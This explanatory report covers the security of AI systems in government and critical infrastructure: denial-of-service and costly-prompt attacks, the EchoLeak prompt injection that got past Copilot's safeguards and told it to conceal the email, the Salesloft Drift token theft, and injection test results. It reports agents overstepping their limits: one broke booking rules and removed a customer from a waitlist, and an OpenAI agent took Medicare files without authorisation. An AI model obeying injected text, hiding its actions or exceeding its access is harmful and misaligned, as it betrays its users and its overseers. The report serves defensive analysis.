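# Securing AI systems in government and critical infrastructure: cyber threats, insider sabotage and the cost of too much security

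## Which AI systems governments and infrastructure operators use, and what can go wrong with them

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose loss would endanger public safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. Its operators depend on two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks or the breakers in a substation. Operators use artificial intelligence (AI) in both, and government departments use it too. Outsiders can attack these systems, insiders can steal or sabotage them, and a failed part can stop them. Security measures also take money, slow work and occasionally cause outages.

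In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) dated one early use of AI, scanning security logs for anomalies, to the 1990s. The US federal reports and other literature they examined contained no explicit example of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in operational technology. For many of the uses described, they could not tell what type of AI the operator had in mind, which matters because the types fail in different ways.

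### Three kinds of AI in use

A predictive model uses sensor readings to estimate something the operator cannot see directly, such as whether a bearing is wearing out. Engineers train it on past readings and maintenance records so that it captures the patterns that preceded failures. In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies report that some modern industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models that flag abnormal readings, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. They illustrate a larger system with a hypothetical operator who wants 30 days' warning before a generator breaks down and hopes to cut downtime by a quarter.

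Office staff are more likely to use an assistant built on a large language model, which produces text in reply to a request in ordinary language. These models usually include some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A person normally reads the draft or summary before it has any effect. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, used some AI tools to help compile its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Language models typically run on the business network, while predictive models run in the layers of an industrial plant closer to the machinery.

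Besides producing text, an agent calls other software, opens files and changes records, often without a human checking each step. ASD (2026) likewise distinguishes AI that mainly generates information for a person to review from AI that can make decisions, enter an organisation's systems and act there with limited intervention. CISA and ASD's ACSC place agents on the business network too, for jobs such as improving workflows.

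In an Australian case from August 2026, a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. No government system was involved, but an agent with similar access to a benefits database or a maintenance schedule could alter payments or work orders in the same way.

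### What can fail, and what causes it

Each of these systems is a chain of parts. In the hypothetical generator example, the data come from sensors. A badly calibrated sensor will distort the model's estimates, and so will data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data to make the model misbehave. Collecting a plant's data in one place also creates a risk, because an intruder who copies it can plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

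An AI model can go wrong without an attacker. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of drift, a loss of accuracy when a plant changes and its new readings no longer resemble the training data. Language models also produce plausible but false answers. Engineers often cannot explain how a model reached an output, so they need longer to find a fault and recover from it.

The ordinary software around the model has flaws, which vendors patch for as long as they support the product. The Queenslander's *‘Take action’* (2026) reported that ASD considers unsupported software Australia's biggest cyber security weakness. Assistants and agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text where an AI system will read it, written so that the system follows it as an instruction.

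AI systems also depend on hardware, including sensors, servers, power supplies and cooling. The network connecting the parts can be too slow for a process that needs an immediate answer, and a connection to a vendor's cloud service gives outsiders a possible way in. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the internet. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that the vast majority of OT environments have not had one for a long time. Some operators still believe that they do.

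False alarms tire operators and can lead them to shut down healthy equipment. Staff who rely on the model for years may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

The causes of these failures fall into three groups, and each needs a different defence. Outside intrusion gets the most attention. In 2026 Mike Burgess, who heads Australia's domestic intelligence agency ASIO, confirmed that state-backed intruders had mapped a network in the country's critical infrastructure and kept their access to it, probably in preparation for sabotage. The security firm CyberCX (2026) described this as the first such disclosure in Australia. In the TechTarget article, Dragos, another security vendor, described several groups studying how to disrupt physical processes once they are inside a plant. Attacks that achieve a physical effect remain rare. Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 worldwide in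 2025. All three companies sell protection against such attacks, so their account of the trend deserves some caution, though Waterfall's low count does little to help it sell its products. Harrington adds that organised criminals mostly want money and have little interest in injuring people, and that fear of retaliation probably restrains states.

An insider is someone who has, or recently had, legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor. A firewall at the edge of the network does little against someone who already works behind it. Equipment can also fail without an adversary, such as when a battery catches fire, a disk dies or a cooling pump stops. Adding AI to a plant adds components, and each one brings new ways for the whole plant to fail.

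In 2026 these categories became harder to apply, because AI agents run by their own developers, in training or in tests, reached real organisations' systems without authorisation. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained public and non-public files from an ageing statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff first noticed the email a day later. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor",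 as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions other agents that accessed a research organisation's non-public data and altered a third party's database. India's cyber response agency, CERT-In, said that agents had accessed confidential data at Indian organisations during testing, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026). Defenders therefore have to allow for intrusions that no person ordered. In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that AI companies would have to disclose such events immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia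 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the review recommends only that officials consider a reporting duty, with no rule or start date set.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the harm from all these causes by which of three aims it undermines. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. The Medicare agent violated it, and so does a thief who copies a model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and whoever holds them can run it. Integrity means nobody has altered data or software without authority. Data poisoning violates it, and the gym agent's change to the waiting list was a minor breach. Availability is the share of time a system can do its work.

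A tax office or a hospital's records department will often put confidentiality first, because it cannot take back a leaked file. Plant operators usually put keeping the system running ahead of confidentiality, because a city's water supply has to keep its pressure and a power grid has to match supply to demand from one second to the next. Security measures that work well in an office can therefore disrupt a plant. A short login delay may hold up an operator in an emergency, and installing a patch may mean stopping the process that the computer controls.

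Physical safety is separate from all three aims. OT failures can injure people, and CISA and ASD's ACSC mention dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples. Keeping a system available usually also keeps people safe, but the safe response to an overheating boiler is to shut it down, even though that makes it unavailable.

In October 2026 Abigail Bradshaw, ASD's director-general, urged organisations to reverse the usual ranking for now and put the security of their systems ahead of availability, because new AI models are finding more vulnerabilities. She also told the public to expect frequent outages from attacks and software updates. Her case is strong because an unpatched flaw also threatens availability, so a planned two-hour stop may prevent an unplanned two-week one. The argument is strongest where a restart is quick and harmless, and weaker for equipment that takes days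 to bring back safely. A patch can also cause an outage, as one did on a classified US network in November 2026.

### Two formulas for the cost of security

Engineers calculate availability from two averages, the running time between one failure and the next and the time it takes to repair a failure:

Availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

If a system runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes four hours to repair, its availability is 1,000/1,004, or 99.6%. Suppose a new security rule bars the vendor from connecting remotely. A technician now has to travel to the site and pass a check at the gate, so repair takes twelve hours and availability falls to 1,000/1,012, or 98.8%. Over a year of continuous operation, downtime rises from about 35 hours to about 104. To make up for that, the rule would have to prevent enough failures to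 triple the time between them, to 3,000 hours.

The formula gives the same result for nine short outages and one long one if they add up to the same number of hours, although a hospital with eight hours of generator fuel would survive the short ones and might not survive the long one. It also leaves out planned stops unless the operator chooses to count them as failures.

To decide whether a security measure is worth having, an operator has to set its whole cost against the harm that it prevents:

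Fall in the probability of harm × loss if the harm occurs > price + cost of lost service + cost of lost time

Over-securing means adding a measure that fails this test, one whose expense, lost service and delay outweigh the harm it prevents. For example, an invented water company buys a product that lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million intrusion from 3% to 1%, which is worth $200,000 a year. The product costs $80,000 and takes up $40,000 of staff time, so it passes. If it also lengthens repairs from four hours to twelve, as in the example above, the company loses another 69 hours of service a year. At $2,000 an hour, that raises the total cost by $138,000 to $258,000, and the product fails. If the chance of an intrusion had started at 4% and the product still lowered it to 1%, the benefit would be $300,000 and the product would pass even with the longer repairs.

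No operator can tell a 3% chance of an attack from a 4% chance. Only 57 physical attacks were recorded worldwide in a year, so a single water company has almost no history from which to calculate a frequency, and what history it has quickly goes out of date. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported a warning from Australia's Department of Home Affairs that frontier AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from days to hours. Official counts are also hard to interpret. ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings of possibly malicious activity over the past year, 80% more than in the year before, but the number depends on how hard the agency looks as well as on how often attackers try. Some intrusions also go uncounted for months. For example, OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion came almost twelve weeks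 after the intrusion itself.

The fall in probability is even harder to estimate, because an operator that suffers no intrusion cannot easily tell whether the new firewall stopped one, whether an older control would have stopped it anyway, or whether nobody tried.

The size of the loss is uncertain for a different reason. ASD puts the average self-reported cost of cybercrime to a medium-sized Australian business at A$141,300. That figure may help such a business to budget, but it can't be used to estimate the loss from a dam failure, where a rare disaster accounts for most of the expected loss. Much of that loss would also fall on people other than the operator, so a utility that counts only its own repair bills and fines will buy too little security from the public's point of view. A regulator can easily demand too much if it doesn't have to pay for the equipment or the downtime.

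ASD has moved towards a less demanding use of the same reasoning. In 2026 it replaced its Essential Eight, a list of eight security practices, with a framework called ASD Essentials, which lets organisations choose how to reach a given outcome and focuses effort where it will reduce risk most, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). To rank measures this way, an operator only has to judge which of them reduces risk more, and an experienced engineer can often do that without knowing either probability. However, the operator can't work out from the ranking alone how many of the measures to adopt.

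## Denial of service: the attack on DeepSeek in January 2025

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable by overloading it or exhausting its resources, and the attacker doesn't need to break in. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers. A week later the company reported attacks on its online services. These services were privately run and were not critical infrastructure. People used R1 through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A government office that rents a model through an API also depends on its supplier's service, and could lose access to the model if that service were attacked.

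### What DeepSeek reported and restricted

At 21:33 Beijing time on 27 January, DeepSeek (2025) opened an entry on its public status page for poor performance of its website and API. At 00:19 it added that it was temporarily limiting registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", and that existing users could log in as usual. It announced a fix three times before closing the entry on 8 February, almost twelve days after opening it. The service still worked for some users during that period.

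Accounts of the registration limit differ. CyberScoop saw a banner saying that new registrations were paused, which DeepSeek soon replaced with one warning that registration "may be busy". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) that the company had restricted sign-up methods other than Chinese mobile numbers. *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* (Landi, 2025) reported that sign-ups appeared to be working again by 6 February, so the limit lasted about ten days. A security expert quoted in that article suspected that DeepSeek had held back new users because of international concern about the app. DeepSeek never said what kind of attacks they were and did not answer TechTarget's questions for *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*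 (2025).

Also on 6 February, DeepSeek stopped selling API credit, this time blaming a shortage of servers, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025). Customers could still spend the credit they had. Sales resumed after nearly three weeks, but a company representative warned that capacity would still be short during the day, according to The Japan Times (2025).

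### An attack or a rush of customers

Heavy demand can disrupt a popular service in much the same way as an attack. DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's list of free apps, and Reuters linked two weeks of server problems to worldwide demand.

Two security firms saw hostile traffic. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) listed three waves of attacks on the API on 25, 26 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average, and two longer ones on the chat site on 20 and 25 January. DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address on 28 January, and two more waves followed that afternoon. XLab, a laboratory at the Chinese security company Qianxin, told Global Times that attacks had begun in early January and that most of the hostile requests began imitating ordinary users on the 27th.

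It is reasonable to accept that someone attacked DeepSeek, even though both firms have something to gain from reporting an attack. NSFOCUS, for example, sells protection against such attacks. Much of the traffic the firms described was of a kind customers do not produce, and their accounts agree on the main techniques used between 20 and 26 January.

It is much harder to show that the attacks caused the outages. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025), a copy of an entry from the company's status page, records a 41-minute outage on the evening of 26 January, which began almost ten hours after that day's wave. IsDown also lists an outage of about two hours that ended on 27 January before that day's wave began. The long incident began more than three hours after that wave. NSFOCUS may have missed other attacks, particularly those XLab described, which imitated users. But XLab put the peak of the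 attacks between 03:00 and 04:00 on 28 January, about three hours after DeepSeek announced them.

XLab also reported that two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) joined the attack on 30 January. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) examined the malicious software behind both but took the link to DeepSeek from XLab, so it does not independently confirm that link. US investigators later caught the operator of one botnet, Rapper Bot, and he reached a plea agreement in August 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that he had wiped the botnet's logs about once a week. The surviving attack records start in April 2025, so they do not cover the attack on DeepSeek.

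Some of the traffic may only have looked hostile. XLab recorded a burst of password-guessing from US addresses on 28 January and found that half the addresses were exits from virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. It thought this might be connected with DeepSeek's restrictions on overseas users.

Nobody outside DeepSeek has published the volumes of both attack traffic and ordinary requests, and without both figures no one can tell how much of the disruption came from the attacks and how much from a shortage of servers. The shortage was probably the larger cause, because DeepSeek kept rationing access for weeks without mentioning an attack. But even small attacks may have done real damage, because a service that is already full takes little extra traffic to overwhelm. NSFOCUS's *Now Released*, a summary of its report on attacks in 2025, describes attackers timing floods to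 product launches and busy periods, when the extra traffic looks like demand. Engineers can also mistake a fault in their own systems for an attack, as Cloudflare's did at first in November 2025.

### Flooding the network

In a flood, the attacker sends more traffic than the victim's network connection or servers can handle, so genuine requests are delayed or lost. A flood from many machines at once is a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack. The machines are often home routers and video recorders whose owners don't know they are being used. In a reflection attack, the attacker forges the victim's return address on requests to unrelated servers, and those servers send their replies to the victim. XLab considers reflection attacks comparatively easy to filter. Requests that resemble a customer's are harder to block, because a filter strict enough to stop them will also stop some customers.

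Rapper Bot's attacks commonly measured two to three terabits (trillions of bits) per second, according to *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska). The criminal complaint put them at hundreds of times the capacity of a typical server in a data centre. An investigator estimated that a 30-second attack of that size could cost a victim between $500 and $10,000. Larger attacks followed, with a record of 31.4 terabits per second, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026), which also counts 47.1 million attacks in 2025, more than double the year before. Most lasted under ten minutes, which leaves little time for a person to respond.

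Rapper Bot and the botnets in the Help Net Security report attacked addresses belonging to the US Department of Defense. Neither account mentions an attack on an AI service used by a public body, which would be the most relevant case for this report. A flood of traffic would still make an agency's AI assistant unreachable if it cut the network connection between the assistant and staff.

The reflection attacks on DeepSeek would have worked as well against a newspaper's website, so they show little about the weaknesses of R1.

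### Requests that are expensive to compute

Another method is to send requests that make the model do much more work than usual. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token they produce takes computing time. Suppose a service can produce 1,000,000 tokens a second. If an ordinary request needs 500 tokens, the service can handle 2,000 of these requests a second. If an attacker's requests need 20,000 tokens each, 50 requests a second use all of its capacity. The attacker therefore needs only one-fortieth as many requests as it would with ordinary ones, and the network connection may look almost idle.

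The service fails earlier if it is already busy. With 1,500 ordinary requests a second, it has spare capacity for 250,000 more tokens a second. If 25 costly requests also arrive every second, they need 500,000 tokens, so the backlog grows by 250,000 tokens each second. After ten minutes the backlog is 150 million tokens, and a new user waits two and a half minutes.

Research on such inputs goes back to *Sponge Examples* by Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who believed theirs was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system. They noticed that two inputs of the same length can take very different amounts of energy and time to process. One reason is that unusual text breaks into more tokens. In their example, a typo in a 16-letter word raises its token count from four to seven. Another reason is that some chips reduce computation by skipping multiplications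 by zero, and certain inputs leave few zeros to skip.

They searched automatically for inputs that take a lot of energy and time to process, in one version with full access to the model and in another only by timing its responses. Language models often used about 30 times as much energy and time as usual, while the effect on image models was smaller. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, a text of 50 characters raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds. The experiments assumed that the attacker faced no rate limit, but many commercial services would impose one. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to the training stage, where tampering slows the model on every later input, which is a risk for operators who outsource training. It also found that cleaning such a model may be too expensive for most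 users.

Reasoning models widened the gap, because they reason for longer when a task seems harder. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested a form of prompt injection that exploits this. They placed an irrelevant but laborious problem in material that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked on the problem without showing the user, then generally gave an answer as good as before, so the user had no reason to complain.

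They tried one general version on nine models, using 100 questions from each of two factual question sets and 150 from a set that requires several steps of reasoning. The largest increases in reasoning tokens were 13-fold and 46-fold on the factual sets and 12-fold on the third. The 46-fold increase is so large in good part because OpenAI's o1 started from only about 160 tokens on those questions and rose to 7,440. On the other factual set, o1 went from 570 to 7,150. DeepSeek's R1 rose from 550 to 3,190 on that set. In a separate test of coding agents, the increase ranged from negligible to almost 13-fold, depending on the agent and where the problem was hidden, and all the finished programs passed their tests.

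Newer models were no more resistant. Under attack, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 reasoning tokens, while the company's Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900. Fable 5 also costs more than 16 times as much per token. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends this kind of attack to robots, where a late decision can be physically dangerous.

In these experiments, Kumar and colleagues measured the cost of single requests and did not try to bring down a service. A large provider can absorb many such requests, but a small agency with a fixed monthly budget might use up its credit long before they overloaded its supplier's servers. The reports on DeepSeek describe floods of traffic and contain no evidence that anyone used costly prompts.

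### What the defences cost legitimate users

A rate limit caps how much each account may use in a given time, and its effect depends on whether the operator counts requests or tokens. In the example above, a limit of ten requests a minute would force an attacker to use 12,000 accounts to fill the service with ordinary requests, but only 300 with requests that need much more computation. If the operator instead allows 5,000 tokens a minute, the attacker needs 12,000 accounts for either kind of request. The drawback is that an analyst with a legitimate 20,000-token question uses four minutes' allowance at once.

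Request limits do most harm when legitimate demand jumps. An emergency-management agency might have 300 staff who each send four requests an hour, or 1,200 in total, under a contract that allows 3,000. If a storm leads each of them to send 20, the supplier receives 6,000 requests an hour and refuses half of them while staff are summarising damage reports and drafting warnings. To the supplier, a fivefold jump from one customer looks like an attack or a stolen password. If the emergency lasts eight hours, the agency loses the equivalent of four hours' service, but its availability for the year is still 99.95%. The agency could negotiate a higher emergency limit in advance, but an intruder with a stolen staff login could use that limit too.

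An output cap stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. This limits the damage from any one request, but a reasoning model that reaches the cap before it finishes its working may return an incomplete answer or none, and the customer may still have to pay. When Kumar and colleagues had another model remove irrelevant text from the material that the model reads, accuracy fell from 60% to 40% or lower. Rewriting the text instead reduced the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy to between 40% and 50%. Three products designed to detect prompt injection failed to flag the attack. A more promising idea, which Kumar and colleagues did not test, is to set the amount of reasoning based on the user's question alone.

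Identity checks make it harder to create thousands of accounts. DeepSeek's preference for Chinese phone numbers was a crude identity check that shut out legitimate new users abroad but didn't affect existing users. A public agency could easily check its own staff, because it already knows who they are. If a service open to all citizens required such checks, it would exclude people without the right phone or document, including some who may need the service most.

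Reserved capacity is computing power that a supplier holds for one customer. The storm-hit agency would have to pay all year for five times the computing power it normally uses. The Rapper Bot complaint likewise says that spare network capacity and specialised defences "can themselves be prohibitively expensive". Reserved servers also don't help if attack traffic fills the network connection to them.

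A second supplier protects against both floods and shortages. The agency has to maintain another contract, check that its prompts work on another model and trust another company with its data. Both suppliers may rely on the same network provider, and if the first supplier fails, its other customers may rush to the second. For work that cannot wait a day, this is still probably the best of these defences, because the agency can switch without first finding out whether an attack or a rush of customers caused the failure.

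## Social engineering of people and AI assistants: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesloft Drift

An attacker who wants an organisation's data may find it easiest to deceive a person who already has access to it, which is called social engineering. Its best-known form is phishing, in which a message tricks the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. A message can also mislead an AI assistant that reads its user's email, as researchers demonstrated in 2025 on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the US House of Representatives adopted later that year. Also in 2025, thieves used Salesloft Drift, an AI chat product, to get into many companies' systems, but they did so with stolen access tokens rather than by misleading the AI.

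### How an email could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and other office programs. When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the emails and files that the user can open and adds the relevant ones to its language model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets Copilot answer questions about an organisation's own projects. It also lets a stranger add text to the model's input by emailing the user.

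Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found a way to exploit this and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. It follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The employee sees what looks like a broken image. Security specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to click on anything, although the victim still has to use Copilot.

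The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the model, but the researchers' instructions read like a request to a human colleague. A filter removed links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The third safeguard blocked images from unapproved websites, but the researchers routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. If the third safeguard had worked, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

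Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral write that part of the fix strips embedded images and links of the overlooked type from incoming outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Restricting it comes closer to addressing the cause, but may make Copilot ignore emails that the user needs.

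Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained customer data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. But customers could hardly have checked, because the email also instructed Copilot not to mention it. The case shows that a widely used commercial AI assistant had a serious flaw of this kind, but it does not show how often criminals try such attacks.

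The only known attackers to use EchoLeak were researchers, so Reddy and Gujral overstate a little when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial service. The software developer Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

### Where the likeness to deceiving a person fails

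Prompt injection works much like a con. An attacker who lacks access uses that of a person or AI assistant that is deceived by the message. The EchoLeak email cited compliance to justify an odd request, as a caller posing as an auditor might. Some of the pressures used on people also work on AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to hijack AI agents and identifies 27 strategies. Promises of reward and threats of punishment ranked third, with a success rate of 4.0%.

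Participants' most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was to insert text that imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model would carry on from it. This has no real counterpart among people, since a clerk may believe a forged letter but will not mistake it for her own thoughts. It can work on a model because the model receives its user's request, its operator's rules and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. Developers train models to give instructions from some sources more weight than others, but the right wording can overcome this learned tendency. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the typed text separately, but a language model reads both together. Reddy and Gujral point out that checking the text before the model reads it is not a reliable substitute, because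 ordinary language has no fixed form to check.

An attacker can also often rent the model, test messages in private and send only the one that works, whereas telephoning the same clerk 300 times would arouse suspicion. The same message may then work elsewhere. One template in the competition, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

In other respects an assistant is easier to protect than a person. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability for all its customers at once, whereas no employer can correct the habits of its whole staff that quickly. An operator can also bar an assistant from sending anything outside the organisation, a rule that would be unworkable for most employees.

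### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift, made by Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Companies can also connect it to their email and to Salesforce, a service for keeping records of customers and support cases. These connections often use OAuth tokens, strings of characters that let one program access another without a password. Anyone who steals a token gets the same access, and a second identity check at login does not stop them because the login has already happened.

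Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, to investigate. Mandiant traced the intrusion to 22 March 2025, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its page for security notices. Between March and June the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where programmers store code. They downloaded material, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took customers' tokens.

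From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the stolen tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. On 9 August they also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, almost five months after the intrusion began. Google at first relayed Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

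Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but the site reported that only 22 companies had confirmed they were affected by early September. The larger number probably includes organisations that were exposed but lost little or nothing. The software company Elastic, for example, found that the breach had exposed one email account but that the attackers had not reached its Salesforce data.

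Google attributed the theft to UNC6395, its label for a group of intruders it has not matched to a known organisation. ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach* (2025) reported that a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had claimed responsibility, but that nobody had verified the claim.

From the time the attackers took the tokens, the attack was credential theft, and they did not need to deceive the customers' staff or message Drift's chatbot. It is not known whether they deceived anyone at Salesloft. CyberScoop noted in September that the company had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account, and Mandiant's final summary mentions that they used GitHub access tokens but doesn't explain how they got them. They may have phished a programmer or found a token in a carelessly shared file. A separate campaign against Salesforce customers did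 rely on deceptive phone calls, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* distinguishes it from the Drift theft.

The thieves could have done the same with any program that held as many customers' access tokens, so the theft is not evidence of weaknesses in AI models, even though Drift was an AI product. The case matters for AI because assistants become more useful as they connect to more systems, so their makers collect tokens. A government department could lose its records through its supplier even if the model it chose resisted every prompt injection.

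The response also disrupted customers' work. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. That outage alone limited Drift's availability for the year to about 97%. The chatbot disappeared from customers' websites, and some connections to other software came back after Drift did. Salesforce also cut its link to Salesloft's main sales platform, where Mandiant found only limited exploration by the attackers. Users of that platform had to import records by other means and could not see their sales forecasts. Cutting the link probably prevented little, but it was a reasonable precaution because Salesforce did not yet know how far the attackers had got, and wrongly leaving the link in place could have exposed many more customers.

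Cheaper measures, taken in advance, can limit the damage from such a theft. A stolen token is less useful to a thief if it can read only support cases rather than every record, or if it expires after an hour rather than a year. Larsen and colleagues recommend limits on session length, and Salesloft shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges. Connections with short-lived tokens need renewing more often, and some will fail when they are needed. Shortening the life of the access token alone achieves little if the thief also steals the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens.

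### How well defences against prompt injection work

The largest body of evidence comes from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, which acted as office assistants, wrote software or operated a computer screen. In each scenario, a participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model carried out a specified harmful action and then gave the user an answer that hid it.

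Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely do. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, and a real attacker might have several.

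Even a 0.5% success rate could be too high for an assistant that reads thousands of outside messages. If each malicious email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the chances are not independent. Nobody defeated Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so the risk in the other 13 was higher than the average suggests. An agency therefore learns more from testing the tasks it plans to give an assistant than from the model's overall score.

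Newer models do better on this type of test. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though this result comes from a report by Anthropic, the model's developer. On a test by Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous model. Buyers struggle to compare developers. In May 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

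A stronger attacker can undo much of this progress. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models in 100 invented scenarios against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and the full budget of up to 320 attempts in 66. Three models with openly published weights each held out in only one scenario. Against weaker attacking models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in about 97% to 100% of scenarios, depending on the attacker, so a good score may not last once attackers get a better model.

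The researchers switched off the defences that Google normally places around its Gemini models. They also had the attacker try to trigger harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a request about tutoring. A model might be more likely to refuse an instruction to send files to a stranger. These results measure how well a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, and a complete product might do better.

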